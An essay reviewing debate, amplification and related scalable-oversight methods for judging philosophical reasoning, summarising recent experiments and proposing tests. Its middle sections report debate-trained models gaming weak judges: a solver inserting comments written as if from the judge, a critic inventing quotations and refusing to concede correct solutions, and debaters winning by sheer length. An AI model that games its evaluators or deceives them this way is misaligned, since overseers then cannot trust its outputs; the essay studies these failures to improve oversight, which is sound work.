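*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives simpler rules for the same class of stable arguments. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and says which are true. If Bob can show that a few errors would overturn her conclusion, she loses immediately. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend on the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that one.

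Suppose Alice says 66 of 99 papers support her claim, when most don't. At least 17 of the 66 must then not support it, so Bob has at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding one of these by picking at random. If the debate has three such levels, one debate exposes the lie with a probability of at least 1 in 64, and about 190 debates expose it with a probability of 95%. Checking everything would mean checking $99^3$, or about 970,000, claims. If Alice says only 50 of the 99 papers support her, a single error would overturn the majority, so she loses under any reasonable limit on sensitivity.

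These rules make honesty the best strategy on every question, whatever the opponent does. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable. They also prove that no rules can do substantially better on such arguments if the debaters can consult human judgement but can't inspect how it works.

In philosophy, a stable argument is not the same as a good one. A deductive argument usually needs all of its premises, so one with three premises has a $\rho$ of 3. If each premise rests on three more, and so on for four levels, there are 81 claims at the bottom and random checking saves no work, which is tolerable because 81 claims aren't many. A more serious problem is that both sets of rules require everyone to agree in advance on how the subclaims determine the conclusion. Going by the majority of published papers is reasonable for some scientific questions, but going by the majority of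 arguments would work poorly in ethics, where one counterexample might defeat a theory that ten considerations support.

Other theorists are questioning the framework. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies similar guarantees when one model proves its answer to the judge without an opponent. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that AI systems' advantage over people probably comes less from computation than from facts they have learned, so debate theory should be about learning. Barnes and Christiano had raised the related problem that an expert may distrust an argument because similar ones have gone wrong before, but be unable to justify this distrust to a judge step by step. Experienced philosophers probably rely on such hunches too.

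### When the last claim is an intuition

All of these theorems treat the judge's verdict on the last claim as correct by definition. That makes sense when the claim is that a certain number is prime. In the debate about a life barely worth living, the judge had to decide whether it is permissible to impose suffering on someone who would not otherwise exist. One judge might find this obviously permissible and rule for Alice, while another might find it obviously wrong and rule for Bob.

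Even perfect debate would therefore only show judges what their own intuitions imply. This is still useful, because people often don't know this. But if an intuition is mistaken, the mistake will carry over into the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic errors in human judgement among the problems their rules don't solve.

Irving and colleagues acknowledge that someone could trust debate to tell cats from dogs but doubt that it would persuade people to give up mistaken moral views. They suggest choosing a subject on which people's unaided answers are biased and testing whether longer debates reduce the bias. In ethics, researchers could describe the same case in two ways that shouldn't affect people's verdicts, and see whether debate brings those verdicts closer together. The test would show whether debate can correct at least one kind of error, though not which verdict was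 right.

A commenter under *Debate update* objected that most bad arguments can't be traced to a single false step, because people's mistaken beliefs support one another. For example, an atheist may argue that God can't explain the complexity of life, because God would be even more complex. A Christian may reply that God is perfectly simple, as Catholic doctrine has long held. Each side can answer every objection from within its own system. Another commenter replied that all arguments rest on unproven assumptions. Both commenters are right, and debate can still help by identifying the assumption that divides the two sides, as it did with the unconsenting child. But the judge's choice between those assumptions is much weaker evidence of the right answer than the judge's check of a prime number.

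Often both sides are partly right. The rules partly allow for this, because Alice and Bob choose their own answers. If the best answer is that creating such a life is permissible but regrettable, either debater can say so and attack an opponent who overstates the case. Barnes and Christiano also have the judge decide which answer is better instead of which is true. Weighing many considerations is harder, because a debate follows only one of them. Irving and colleagues suggest that one debater summarize the balance of evidence and the other challenge any part of the summary. They note that this works perfectly when the considerations simply add up, but in philosophy it is rarely clear whether they do.

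A debater can also argue that nobody knows the answer. In philosophy, debaters can nearly always make this argument, and it is sometimes correct. The judge should reward it only if the debater can show why the question is too hard, because debate would be useless if debaters could always win by saying that nothing is certain.

Rhetoric is another problem. Irving and colleagues admit that training a superhuman AI system to be convincing sounds dangerous, and they rely on the opponent to expose misleading statements. This should work for tricks that the opponent can explain briefly. But if a slogan takes one sentence and the correction takes a page, a limit on the length of statements favours the slogan. The last claim is especially vulnerable to rhetoric, because neither side has any arguments left. Bob could describe the child's suffering so vividly that the judge sides with him, even if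 Alice points out that a vivid description is not a reason. Developers can at least ask for the judge's opinion after each statement. The debate isn't settling the question if that opinion keeps moving toward whoever spoke last.

Cooper and colleagues reply that philosophy has few alternatives to weighing arguments. Where people agree on what makes an answer true, a capable and well-intentioned AI system could in principle find the true answer without human oversight. In philosophy, the only clear alternative is not to use AI. That is a good reason to have models produce arguments for people to assess, but models can also do this by writing critiques for experts to rate, without being rewarded for winning. Rewarding the winner makes sense only if misleading a judge is harder than exposing the attempt, which the theory assumes but does not prove.

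## Debate between models: what the experiments found

Researchers can test whether exposing a falsehood is easier than defending one if they use questions whose answers they already know. Most experiments test only whether a debate helps a judge choose the right answer. Fewer test whether training on debates makes the debaters more truthful, or whether a model trained this way reasons better by itself. The last of these matters most for teaching a model philosophy.

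### Debates about a hidden text

The early experiments used QuALITY, a set of hard reading-comprehension questions about long texts. Parrish and colleagues (2022) had people debate the answers in one or two turns while other people judged. The debates did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy.

Michael and colleagues (2023) hid the text from the judge, so that the debaters knew something the judge didn't. They compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge asks questions. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports that debate worked in the 2023 study when the debaters were skilled people, but not when they were copies of GPT-4. Khan and colleagues (2024) also hid the text but used stronger models, and their debates helped weaker models judge. Making the debaters more persuasive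 made the judges more accurate, which is encouraging because it could have made them less accurate.

Debate has an easy way to succeed when the judge can't read the text, though. If one debater misdescribes a story, the other can quote the sentence that disproves the claim, and the judge learns a fact. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage too. They infer that some of the gains came from finding evidence, not from checking arguments better.

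Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on mathematics, code and logic problems that the judge could see in full. Debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller than on tasks where only the debaters could see the source text, and debate didn't consistently beat asking the judge for the answer directly. The mathematics, code and logic tasks are closer to philosophy, where debaters usually have no hidden text to quote. For example, the three lines of the Aunt Dahlia argument contain everything needed to find its flaw.

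### When the judge can see everything

Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps a weaker model judge a stronger model's solutions. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. The stronger model proposed a solution and argued for it, and the same model, acting as critic, said whether it agreed. The weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. In the consultancy condition there was no critic. No model had to defend an assigned answer, so the comparison is fairer than some earlier ones, in which the lone adviser might have to argue for a false answer.

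Each judge's score is its *macro-F1*, which averages how well it identifies right solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right and a judge approves them all. Its accuracy is 70%, but it scores 0.82 on the right solutions and 0 on the wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.41. The table gives the gain in percentage points of macro-F1. The last two columns show how often the judge had worked through the problem itself when it reached a correct verdict.

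| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

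The gains in the first three rows are statistically significant, though a simpler prompt reduced the first gain to 7.3 points. In those three pairs, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge kept doing its own checking. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarized what the critic said.

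Most of the benefit came from judges approving fewer wrong solutions. Approving wrong solutions is the more important error to fix before using a judge's verdicts as rewards, because it trains the model to produce more of them. Adding rebuttals after the critic's first message changed almost nothing. An item in LMCA also consists of a position and a single critique, so this evidence suggests it already has the most useful part of a debate.

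Five pairs of models are too few to settle why debate helped some judges and not others. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), a post by the same team, attributes the difference to whether the judge is capable enough. In the paper, the team argues that the gap between critic and judge predicts the results better, but admits that it can't cleanly separate the effect of this gap from that of general capability.

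### Judges who already have an opinion

Judges of a philosophical debate often already have a view on the question. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested whether debate can correct a mistaken view. Rahman and colleagues (2025) had used a similar method to study debates over controversial claims, dividing human and model judges by their prior beliefs. Carro and colleagues had each person judge only one debate, so that an earlier debate couldn't influence the verdict.

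They chose ten developments in science and technology that most people know little about. For example, somebody who thinks that supersonic airliners never existed will probably also believe that American policy in the 1970s dealt only with exploratory research. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true and a false statement on such a point, in three turns of up to 100 words each. About half the judges started with the wrong general belief. Across all the experiments with people, there were 507 judges. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

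| What the judges received | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A debate | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| A debate, then a question on a related point | 50.6 | 58.4 |
| A single adviser | 51.3 | 48.8 |
| A debate, then a group vote weighted by confidence | 45.8 | 65.3 |

Only the first and last improvements are statistically significant. The first is less impressive than it looks, because the judges who saw a debate had started about ten points below those who saw an adviser. If some of them had guessed badly the first time, their answers would have tended to improve anyway. Afterwards, the two groups were only about nine points apart. Still, the result is better evidence for debate than Parrish and colleagues found, since these judges had no hidden text to learn about and many began with a mistaken belief.

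Judges' confidence after a debate was a useful guide to their accuracy. In an analysis by Carro and colleagues, judges who were at least 85% confident were right 75.0% of the time, compared with 61.3% for all judges. Only 27.6% of the judges were that confident.

Model judges gained less from debate. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. When models were instructed to hold a false belief about the topic, debate lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 13.1% to 8.1% and raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 3.5% to 20.2%. A model told to hold a belief may not respond to counterarguments as a person who sincerely holds it would, but the difference between these two models suggests that developers need to test each judge separately.

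Letting several model judges discuss the debate sometimes made their judgments worse. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up right answers 16.5% of the time but corrected wrong ones only 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, they gave up right answers 11.1% of the time and corrected wrong ones 27.8% of the time. Developers who want a jury for philosophical arguments should therefore use different models rather than copies of one, even if that one has the best score on LMCA.

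Carro and colleagues knew the history of supersonic aircraft, so they could tell whether a judge who changed their mind had corrected a mistake or made one. If the debate had been about free will, they could have counted the judges who changed their minds, but they could not have determined how many of those changes were improvements.

### Training the debaters

All the experiments described so far, apart from the persuasiveness test, used unmodified models as debaters. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained debaters by self-play on QuALITY questions with two possible answers, and judges who read the trained model's debates became more accurate. Because the debaters had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, training couldn't teach them to choose the correct one. It could only teach them to argue for either side in a way that made the correct answer easier for a judge to identify.

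In the 2026 study by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, the debater chose its own answer. One model played both Alice, who solved a mathematics problem, and Bob, who criticized her solution. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was right. If six of the eight votes favored Alice, her reward was 0.75 and Bob's was 0.25. Neither the judge nor the reward used the answer key.

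The researchers compared this with training Alice on the judge's votes alone, and with training her on the answer key itself. They measured the accuracy of her first solution to new problems, before Bob had replied:

| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after a critique | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key. The difference is only two points, and the reported 99.9% probability that debate was better is too high because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. More importantly, Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer with Bob. Without Bob, it fell while her reward kept rising, which is the over-optimization described earlier. Staying near the peak for longer would be valuable in philosophy, because developers without an answer key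 can't tell when to stop training.

Without a critic, Alice learned to insert comments written as if by the judge or Bob, and about 90% of her solutions contained them when training was 30% complete. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. With a critic, Alice dropped such tricks, though she still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. Declaring a problem flawed would be hard to penalize in philosophy, because sometimes the question really is confused.

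This study gives the most direct evidence yet that a debate-trained model reasons better when working alone, on mathematics problems similar to those in training. The researchers checked only final answers, so Alice might sometimes have been right for bad reasons. They also didn't test whether Alice had improved at anything else.

Training made the debater in the Alice role more truthful and the one in the Bob role less so. Alice gave more correct answers, even when her instructions told her to give wrong ones, because solving the problem was the easier way to win. Early in training, Bob often conceded that Alice was right, but by the end he rarely did. His instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, but his reward depended only on Alice losing. When the researchers weakened the judge, Bob invented quotations and accused Alice of misreading the question.

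Letting Alice reply to Bob helped with the weakened judge but not with the standard one. Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from rebuttals, but their critics were untrained and seldom invented objections. Rebuttals are probably more useful against critics that have learned to invent objections during training.

The benefits also depended on careful adjustments. When Bob could write as much as he liked, he won nearly every debate by writing long critiques, so the researchers limited him to between 50 and 150 words. They think a debater will usually learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict it in a similar way. This word limit would be a serious restriction in philosophy. The LMCA critique of approval voting is a little over 200 words long, and the limit would cut it off before it explains why strategic voting matters.

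Having the judge compare two of Alice's solutions instead of assessing one was also meant to make cheating harder, but Alice learned to exploit the judge faster, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. Pairwise judging, which Jia and colleagues used successfully in creative writing, may therefore not work for arguments.

In a side experiment, the researchers cut the training set to a fifth of its size. The gap between rewards on the training problems and on new ones widened a lot for the model trained on the answer key, but only a little for the model trained on the judge's votes. They concluded that tricks for persuading a judge carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. For example, an appeal to authority works on any topic, but a method for solving one equation may not solve the next. This is worrying for philosophy because, if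 philosophical skill is also specific to particular problems, a model trained on a few hundred positions could learn to persuade the judge long before it learned to find flaws.

Other training experiments have had mixed results. Kenton and colleagues describe concurrent work in which debate training made a model's mathematical answers more accurate, but its critic increasingly deceived the judge with spurious objections. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models under the prover-estimator rules, where one side estimates the probability that the other's subclaims are true. The theory behind these rules assumes that each side finds nearly the best reply to the other and that the training signal reflects the intended incentives. Guan and Hou found that these assumptions systematically failed to hold.

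Lang, Huang and Li (2025) used debate to improve the supervisor instead. They trained a strong model on a weaker model's labels, after fine-tuning the weaker model on material from debates between strong models. This avoids giving the strong model a fixed judge to exploit, but the supervisor learns from the same debaters it is supposed to supervise. That is safe only if their debates are mostly informative to begin with.

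### Has oversight by debate been underwhelming?

In his essay on human-like philosophy, Carlsmith hopes that debate and similar methods, known as *scalable oversight*, will eventually assess philosophical reasoning better than the best human experts can. Wei Dai replied in January 2026 that these methods "seem underwhelming so far", at least judging by public reports, and that they face unique difficulties in philosophy.

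This complaint was fair at the time, because debate had worked mainly when the judge couldn't see a text, and the results were otherwise weak. The later studies make it less convincing for mathematics and code. Gains of 7 to 16 points from a single critique are substantial, and keeping a model's accuracy from collapsing during training solves a practical problem. But nobody has shown that debate can train a model better than an answer key can, and in the largest training experiment it needed word limits chosen by trial and error. Debate also remains unproven as a way to supervise models much more capable than their judges.

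The results so far give no reason to think Wei Dai was wrong about philosophy. Almost all the tests hide something from the judge, either a text or just the correct answer, so that the researchers can find out who was right. This design leaves at least two things untested.

A judge can check Bob's objection to a program by tracing what the program does with a particular input. How a judge would check is less clear when Bob objects that a theory of harm gives the wrong verdict on a rescuer who breaks someone's arm. The judge can work out what the theory implies, but may have nothing better than its initial intuition for deciding whether that verdict is wrong. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only judges who checked, so it might help little when a judge can check only part of an objection.

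The structure of a debate may also decide the outcome when the arguments don't. Carro and colleagues avoided having debaters speak one after the other because their earlier study, which used subjective questions, found that this can favour whoever speaks second. In mathematics, researchers could detect this bias with an answer key, but with subjective questions they have to look for it by swapping the order of the speakers.

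### A test on expert-rated arguments

Researchers could use the LMCA ratings to study some of this, though no study described here has done so. They would first test whether debate helps a judge choose.

1. Take two critiques of the same position that experts rated very differently, such as the two replies to Aunt Dahlia.
2. Ask a weaker model which critique is better, with the position and both critiques in full view.
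3. Ask again after a stronger model has chosen a critique and argued for it.
4. Ask once more after a critic has responded to that argument.
5. Compare the ranking errors, and repeat everything with the critiques in the opposite order.

The unaided judge should get as much computation as the other conditions use in total. Otherwise, debate could do better just because it makes the judge think for longer. The researchers should also measure beforehand whether the critic ranks critiques better than the judge does. If it doesn't, we would expect debate not to help, based on the results of Elasky and colleagues, and a failure wouldn't be evidence of anything specific to philosophy.

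The dataset's size limits what this could detect. In the 2025 version, 279 positions had at least two critiques. With one pair of critiques from each position, researchers could probably detect a rise in the share of correctly ordered pairs from 75% to 85%, but not from 75% to 80%. The usable number of positions is smaller because many have only bad critiques, according to Cooper and colleagues. The dataset has since grown, but writing a good critique for each position that lacks one would still help.

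Human judges could take the same test. Before each debate, they would say whether they accept the position, as Carro and colleagues' judges did with beliefs about technology. If debate helped people recognize a strong objection to a view they hold, that would be much better evidence than if it helped them only with objections to views they already reject.

In the second part, researchers would train two copies of the same model, one to write critiques that a judge approves, and the other to write critiques that a judge approves after hearing an opponent attack them. The two copies and the original model would then each critique 100 new positions, with no opponent present. Two experts would rate each of the 300 critiques without knowing which model wrote it. At ten minutes per rating, this would take 100 hours. If the copy trained with an opponent did best, that would be the first good evidence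 that debate improves a model's own philosophical arguments.

Writing and judging might not improve together, so both copies should also rate LMCA critiques of positions they were not trained on. Experts should rate a sample of the opponent's attacks for correctness at several stages of training, because Bob became less candid in mathematics as training went on. If the attacks won more often while becoming less correct, the opponent would be learning to bluff, and the researchers would need to change the rules before trusting the judge's verdicts.

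## Breaking a question into parts and building up from weaker judges

A judge who can't assess a long argument may still be able to answer small questions about it. Debate uses this by having an opponent choose which question the judge must answer. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed *amplification*, which needs no opponent. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of a model answer those, and the model then learns to give the combined answer by itself.

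### The training loop

Amplification repeats these steps:

1. An expert receives a question and asks the current model several subquestions that would help. The expert then uses the replies to answer the original question.
2. A second model learns to imitate how the expert splits questions and combines replies.
3. This imitator takes the expert's place and answers many more questions, with the current model still answering the subquestions.
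4. The current model learns, by supervised fine-tuning, to give the same answers directly, without splitting anything.
5. The improved model answers the subquestions in the next round.

At first the model's replies are random, so the expert can answer only questions that don't require help. Once the model has learned to answer those, the expert can use it to answer slightly harder ones, and so on. Splitting a question can be inefficient, because the model can still learn from ten copies working together if they do even a little better than one. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) calls this version imitative amplification. Christiano and colleagues expect that many important tasks will need another version, in which the expert and the copies supply a reward for reinforcement learning.

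This approach is attractive for philosophy because nobody has to know the right answer. The standard for a good answer comes from the expert's decisions about what to ask and how to weigh the replies.

Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five puzzles. In one of them, a rule sends each of 64 items to another item, and the model has to say which item you reach after applying the rule many times. To find the result of 40 applications, the expert can ask which item you reach after 20, and then which item you reach from there after 20 more. The model learned all five puzzles almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers, though it needed about twice the computation per question. The expert responded only 6,000 to 24,000 times per puzzle, whereas training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples.

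These puzzles were easier than philosophy in two ways. The researchers already knew how to split each puzzle into parts, so a short program could play the expert. The smallest questions, such as where the rule sends item 7, also always received the correct answer. In philosophy, the only answer to the smallest question may be someone's intuition, as with the last claim in a debate.

### Hugh and his copies

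Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018) describes what amplification would approach if it worked perfectly. A man called Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. So Hugh consults a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Christiano calls this HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". He thought it was the best precise definition so far of a person's "enlightened judgment", though he said it had plenty of problems.

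Readers of the post found some of them. If Hugh passes every question on unchanged, the chain of copies never ends and nobody does any work. One reader replied that the process does end if Hugh answers the questions he can and splits the rest into simpler ones. Another pointed out that the definition may have several solutions, including bad ones. For example, every copy might return the same brainwashing message, which persuades its reader to return it too. Christiano agreed that someone would have to rule out such solutions and couldn't rely on the method to avoid them. It seems quite possible for something similar but less exotic to happen in philosophy, with an appealing but mistaken argument convincing every copy that reads it.

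Nobody knows how much such a group could achieve. A reader asked Christiano what ten levels of people could do if each person had one day and could put ten questions to the level below. He guessed that they could get from knowing no calculus to general relativity, but said it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. The reader replied that one day isn't enough to become fluent even in calculus. The group would contain about 1.1 billion copies and do about three million years of work, so if it failed, the cause would be the one-day limit.

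### A small tree for Newcomb's problem

Here is one way to split the question "Should you take only one box in Newcomb's problem?", assuming that the predictor is right 99% of the time:

- How much can you expect to find?
  - If you take one box? \$990,000 on average.
  - If you take both? \$11,000 on average.
- Can your choice change what is in the opaque box?
  - Did the predictor fill it before you chose? Yes.
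  - Can a choice affect the past? No.
- Should you do what would be the best news, or what has the best effects?
  - Is it ever silly to aim for good news? Perhaps. Imagine a gene that causes both cancer and a taste for smoking, while smoking itself is harmless. Giving up smoking would be good news about your genes, but it wouldn't protect you.
  - Is it a point in favour of taking one box that the people who do so get rich? This depends on whether the game is a fair test of how rational they are.

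The tree is useful for showing that the two sides disagree only about the third branch, since both accept the first four answers. But that branch is about as hard as the original question. Its last subquestion nearly restates the original question, so splitting it further could bring the copies back to where they started. The person at the top also has to decide whether the smoking case outweighs the riches, and the tree provides no method for doing so.

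This tree contains ten questions, and larger ones quickly become expensive. With $b$ branches at each of $d$ levels below the original question, the number of calls to the model is

$$N=1+b+b^2+\cdots+b^d$$

Splitting each question into five parts, over three levels, takes $1+5+25+125=156$ model calls. A modest training run of 20,000 questions would need about 3.1 million. Amplification avoids most of these calls because, by the time the model is trained on a hard question, it has already learned to answer the easier subquestions. Each training example then needs only one split, and repeating the training loop replaces the further levels of splitting.

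Errors are hard to avoid in a long chain of steps. If a conclusion needs 20 steps and each is right 97% of the time, the chance that all are right is $0.97^{20}$, or about 54%, assuming independent errors. To reach 90%, each step would have to be right about 99.5% of the time. Asking three copies of a model at every step and taking the majority answer would raise the chance for the whole chain to about 95%, but only if the copies made unrelated mistakes, which is unlikely.

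### What researchers have tried

The nonprofit Ought tested whether people could judge an argument when each of them saw only a small part of it, an approach known as *factored cognition*. The experiment involved no machine learning. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false (Ought 2020). The expert then defended the claim with subclaims and short quotations, whether or not it was true. A second expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw only one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to be valid. The researchers accepted a claim only if every step passed.

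The researchers tried this on 49 reviews, 24 with true claims and 25 with false ones. When judges saw a claim without any evidence, their median estimate was 50% for true and false claims alike, so the judges weren't relying on what they already knew. With subclaims and quotations, the method classified 69% of the claims correctly and accepted only one false claim. But the researchers chose the cutoffs after seeing which ones gave good results. Choosing cutoffs the same way for judges who saw no evidence gave 55% accuracy. With other reasonable cutoffs, accuracy for the full arguments fell to 59% or 55%. The judges also disagreed widely about the same step.

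The mistakes are more informative than the averages. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists, and the quotations supporting it called the activists "kids" and "brats". The full review made clear that they were immature adults, but no short quotation did. In another case, a reviewer was excited that a film was spreading despite a ban in China. The false claim was that he was excited about its political statement spreading, but he cared about its artistic treatment of history. The subclaims covered the politics, the ban and the excitement, and the judges didn't notice that nothing connected the excitement to the politics. The second expert couldn't point this out, because the rules allowed only quotations.

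Later projects replaced some or all of the people with models. In 2021, OpenAI researchers trained GPT-3 to summarize books by summarizing short passages and then summarizing the summaries, so people could judge each step without reading the whole book. In Ought's *Iterated Decomposition* (2023), people inspected a model's steps on questions about scientific papers, found the step that went wrong and improved it. *Learning Adaptive Parallel Reasoning with Language Models* (2025) used reinforcement learning to teach a model when to hand parts of an arithmetic puzzle to copies of itself.

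None of these projects used philosophical questions. Summarizing comes closest, because a text has no single right summary, but people can still check a summary against the text.

### Does philosophy come apart?

Christiano and colleagues argue that people already solve hard problems by dividing them up, since organizations often outperform individuals. Their example is a choice between two designs for a public transport system. Different copies of the model could estimate the costs, the likely delays and the effects on each group of passengers, and a person could then decide how much each matters. Some philosophy can be divided up in a similar way. A journal article may depend on four premises, and a specialist can often assess one of them without an opinion on the others.

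The Aunt Dahlia argument shows how splitting an argument between judges can hide a flaw. One judge correctly classifies the premise that Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline as a factual claim about her. A second judge sees only the premise that all her beliefs are true, which doesn't mention morality, and may well call it factual too. A third confirms that the conclusion follows. Together, they would wrongly conclude that the argument derives a moral conclusion from facts alone. A judge who saw both premises could spot the flaw much more easily. Somebody could add the subquestion "Do her beliefs include moral ones?", but only if they already suspected the second premise.

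Larger parts would help with this but bring a different danger. In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Wei Dai describes a dilemma about learning from people through amplification. If the process gives a person large pieces of a problem, something in those pieces may corrupt the person's judgement, and the model will learn the corrupted version. But small pieces won't contain all the information the model needs. In philosophy, a judge who reads a whole essay can end up accepting its argument uncritically, while one who reads a single paragraph can't tell whether "harm" meant something else three pages earlier.

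Another objection is that the best ideas may not come from dividing a problem into parts. *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* gives the example of the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who was once asked a puzzle about house numbers. He immediately answered with a continued fraction that solved every puzzle of the same kind, and explained that he had simply known the answer would be a continued fraction. The post accepts that explicit reasoning is enough to verify Ramanujan's results, but doubts that it could reproduce the intuitions behind them. A commenter suggested that HCH would have to work out how a mind like Ramanujan's works and then reason the same way, and that the effort required could grow much faster than the size of the problem.

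Philosophers depend on such ideas too. It is hard to see how anyone would come up with the example of the rescuer with the gold bar by splitting up the question of whether it can be wrong to create a happy child. The objection is weaker if the copies only have to check ideas, because one copy could think about the whole question and propose an argument for the others to check. But the copies could show only that the argument survived their objections, whereas other mathematicians were able to prove most of Ramanujan's results.

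The choice of parts also matters. AI Impacts describes philosophical reasoning as the ability to find valid ways of dividing up a subject, so on this view, splitting the question is already much of the philosophy. The tree for Newcomb's problem, for example, is built on the assumption that the question is about a single choice. Somebody else might ask what kind of person it would be best to be before the predictor makes its guess. Most of the old subquestions would then matter less, and new ones would arise, such as whether a person can stick to a plan that no longer benefits them. A model that learned to split questions from the first tree might never generate these. Christiano and colleagues expect that a sophisticated enough model could eventually suggest subquestions itself, but they don't explain how anyone could tell that a new framing was better than the old one.

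A commenter on Wei Dai's *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* raised a more general doubt, that people are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning without regular contact with reality. The commenter expected to learn more about philosophy from building a company than from thinking in isolation. When Wei Dai asked which philosophical questions this would clarify, the commenter mentioned practical decisions and their own values but no traditional problem. Running a company probably won't settle a question like Newcomb's problem, but HCH is an extremely long chain of abstract reasoning, and given the arithmetic of 20 steps, the commenter seems right to distrust it.

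Splitting therefore looks more useful for checking philosophical arguments than for finding them, and at least one judge should read the whole argument. Nobody in these discussions reports measuring this. Researchers could do so with LMCA by comparing a model that rates a critique after reading everything with several copies that each see one step, using the same total computation. If the copies did worse mainly on critiques whose flaw depends on two sentences that are far apart, that would confirm that missing context caused the difference.

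### The escalating ladder

Bentham's Bulldog suggests an *escalating ladder*, which builds up from weaker judges without splitting the question into parts. Philosophers grade a generation of models on how well they reason, and developers use the grades to improve them. The improved models grade the next generation, which grades the one after that. The graders are supposed to assess skill, not whether they agree with the conclusion, unless the conclusion is as bad as the claim that the Earth is flat.

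Building up from weaker judges works only if the graders at each step can recognize philosophy that is better than their own. Bentham's Bulldog argues that it is easier to see that Derek Parfit is doing very good philosophy than to do it as well as he did. A reader on Forethought's site, where the proposal appeared, answered that this was "not at all obvious". Parfit is also a doubtful example, because most people who read him already know his reputation. A fairer test would mix unpublished pages by Parfit with pages by a competent graduate student and ask other graduate students to tell them apart.

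Building up from weaker judges requires graders who can judge work beyond their own ability. Experts can rate a critique faster than they could write one, but that doesn't show they can do this. A person might rate a critique in ten minutes and still be unable to rate one cleverer than anything they could have written in a week.

How much easier it is to recognize good work than to produce it probably depends on what the graders are judging. In 1963, Edmund Gettier published a paper of about three pages with counterexamples to the long-discussed theory that knowledge is justified true belief. In a similar case, someone looks at a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago. Their belief about the time is true, and they have a good reason for it, but they don't know what time it is. Most philosophers quickly accepted that such cases refute the theory, although few had thought of one. A good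 objection is therefore much easier to recognize than to invent. But the same philosophers hadn't recognized that the theory was wrong, because that required thinking of an objection themselves. The ladder should therefore work better for training models to write critiques than to write theories.

Researchers could test the first few steps with existing models. They would have an older model grade critiques written by newer ones, compare its grades with expert ratings of the same critiques, and see how its accuracy changed as the newer models improved. With 200 critiques at ten minutes each, the expert ratings would take about 33 hours. This test can't show what happens above the experts' own level, but a sharp drop in accuracy below that level would cast serious doubt on building up from weaker judges.

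Using several graders at each step might help. *EnsemW2S* (2024) trained a group of weak models and combined their predictions for each token to teach a stronger model, which improved on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of data. However, the weak models had learned from labelled examples, which would be available only at the first step when building up from weaker judges in philosophy.

### How taste could drift

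Small differences in taste can grow from one generation to the next. If each generation's ratings have a correlation of 0.9 with those of its graders, and differ from them at random, the fifth generation's ratings will have a correlation of $0.9^5$, or about 0.59, with those of the original philosophers. By the tenth generation this falls to 0.35. The philosophers couldn't tell from that figure whether the models' taste had become worse than theirs or better, because a generation with better taste would also disagree with them more.

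Departures that all go in the same direction are worse. If the first generation of graders slightly prefers essays that draw many distinctions, the next generation learns to draw more of them, probably comes to regard this as normal, and rewards still more. After several rounds, the models might produce essays full of distinctions that don't matter, even though each set of grades would have looked reasonable to the models that gave it.

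Taste could also become too cautious. Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed Bentham's Bulldog for a 2026 Forethought podcast, doubted that this kind of repeated self-evaluation works well enough. The two also discussed whether selecting against moral reasoning that looks weird to humans could lock in something mediocre. A grader with the ordinary opinions of 1780 might have marked down Jeremy Bentham's claim that the suffering of animals matters morally, and every later generation would have learned to avoid such claims.

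Bentham's Bulldog suggests running several ladders and trusting the conclusions they converge on, but admits that the best possible Kantian may be no better or worse than the best possible utilitarian. Convergence would be stronger evidence if one ladder started with utilitarians and another with their critics than if all the ladders started with the same graders.

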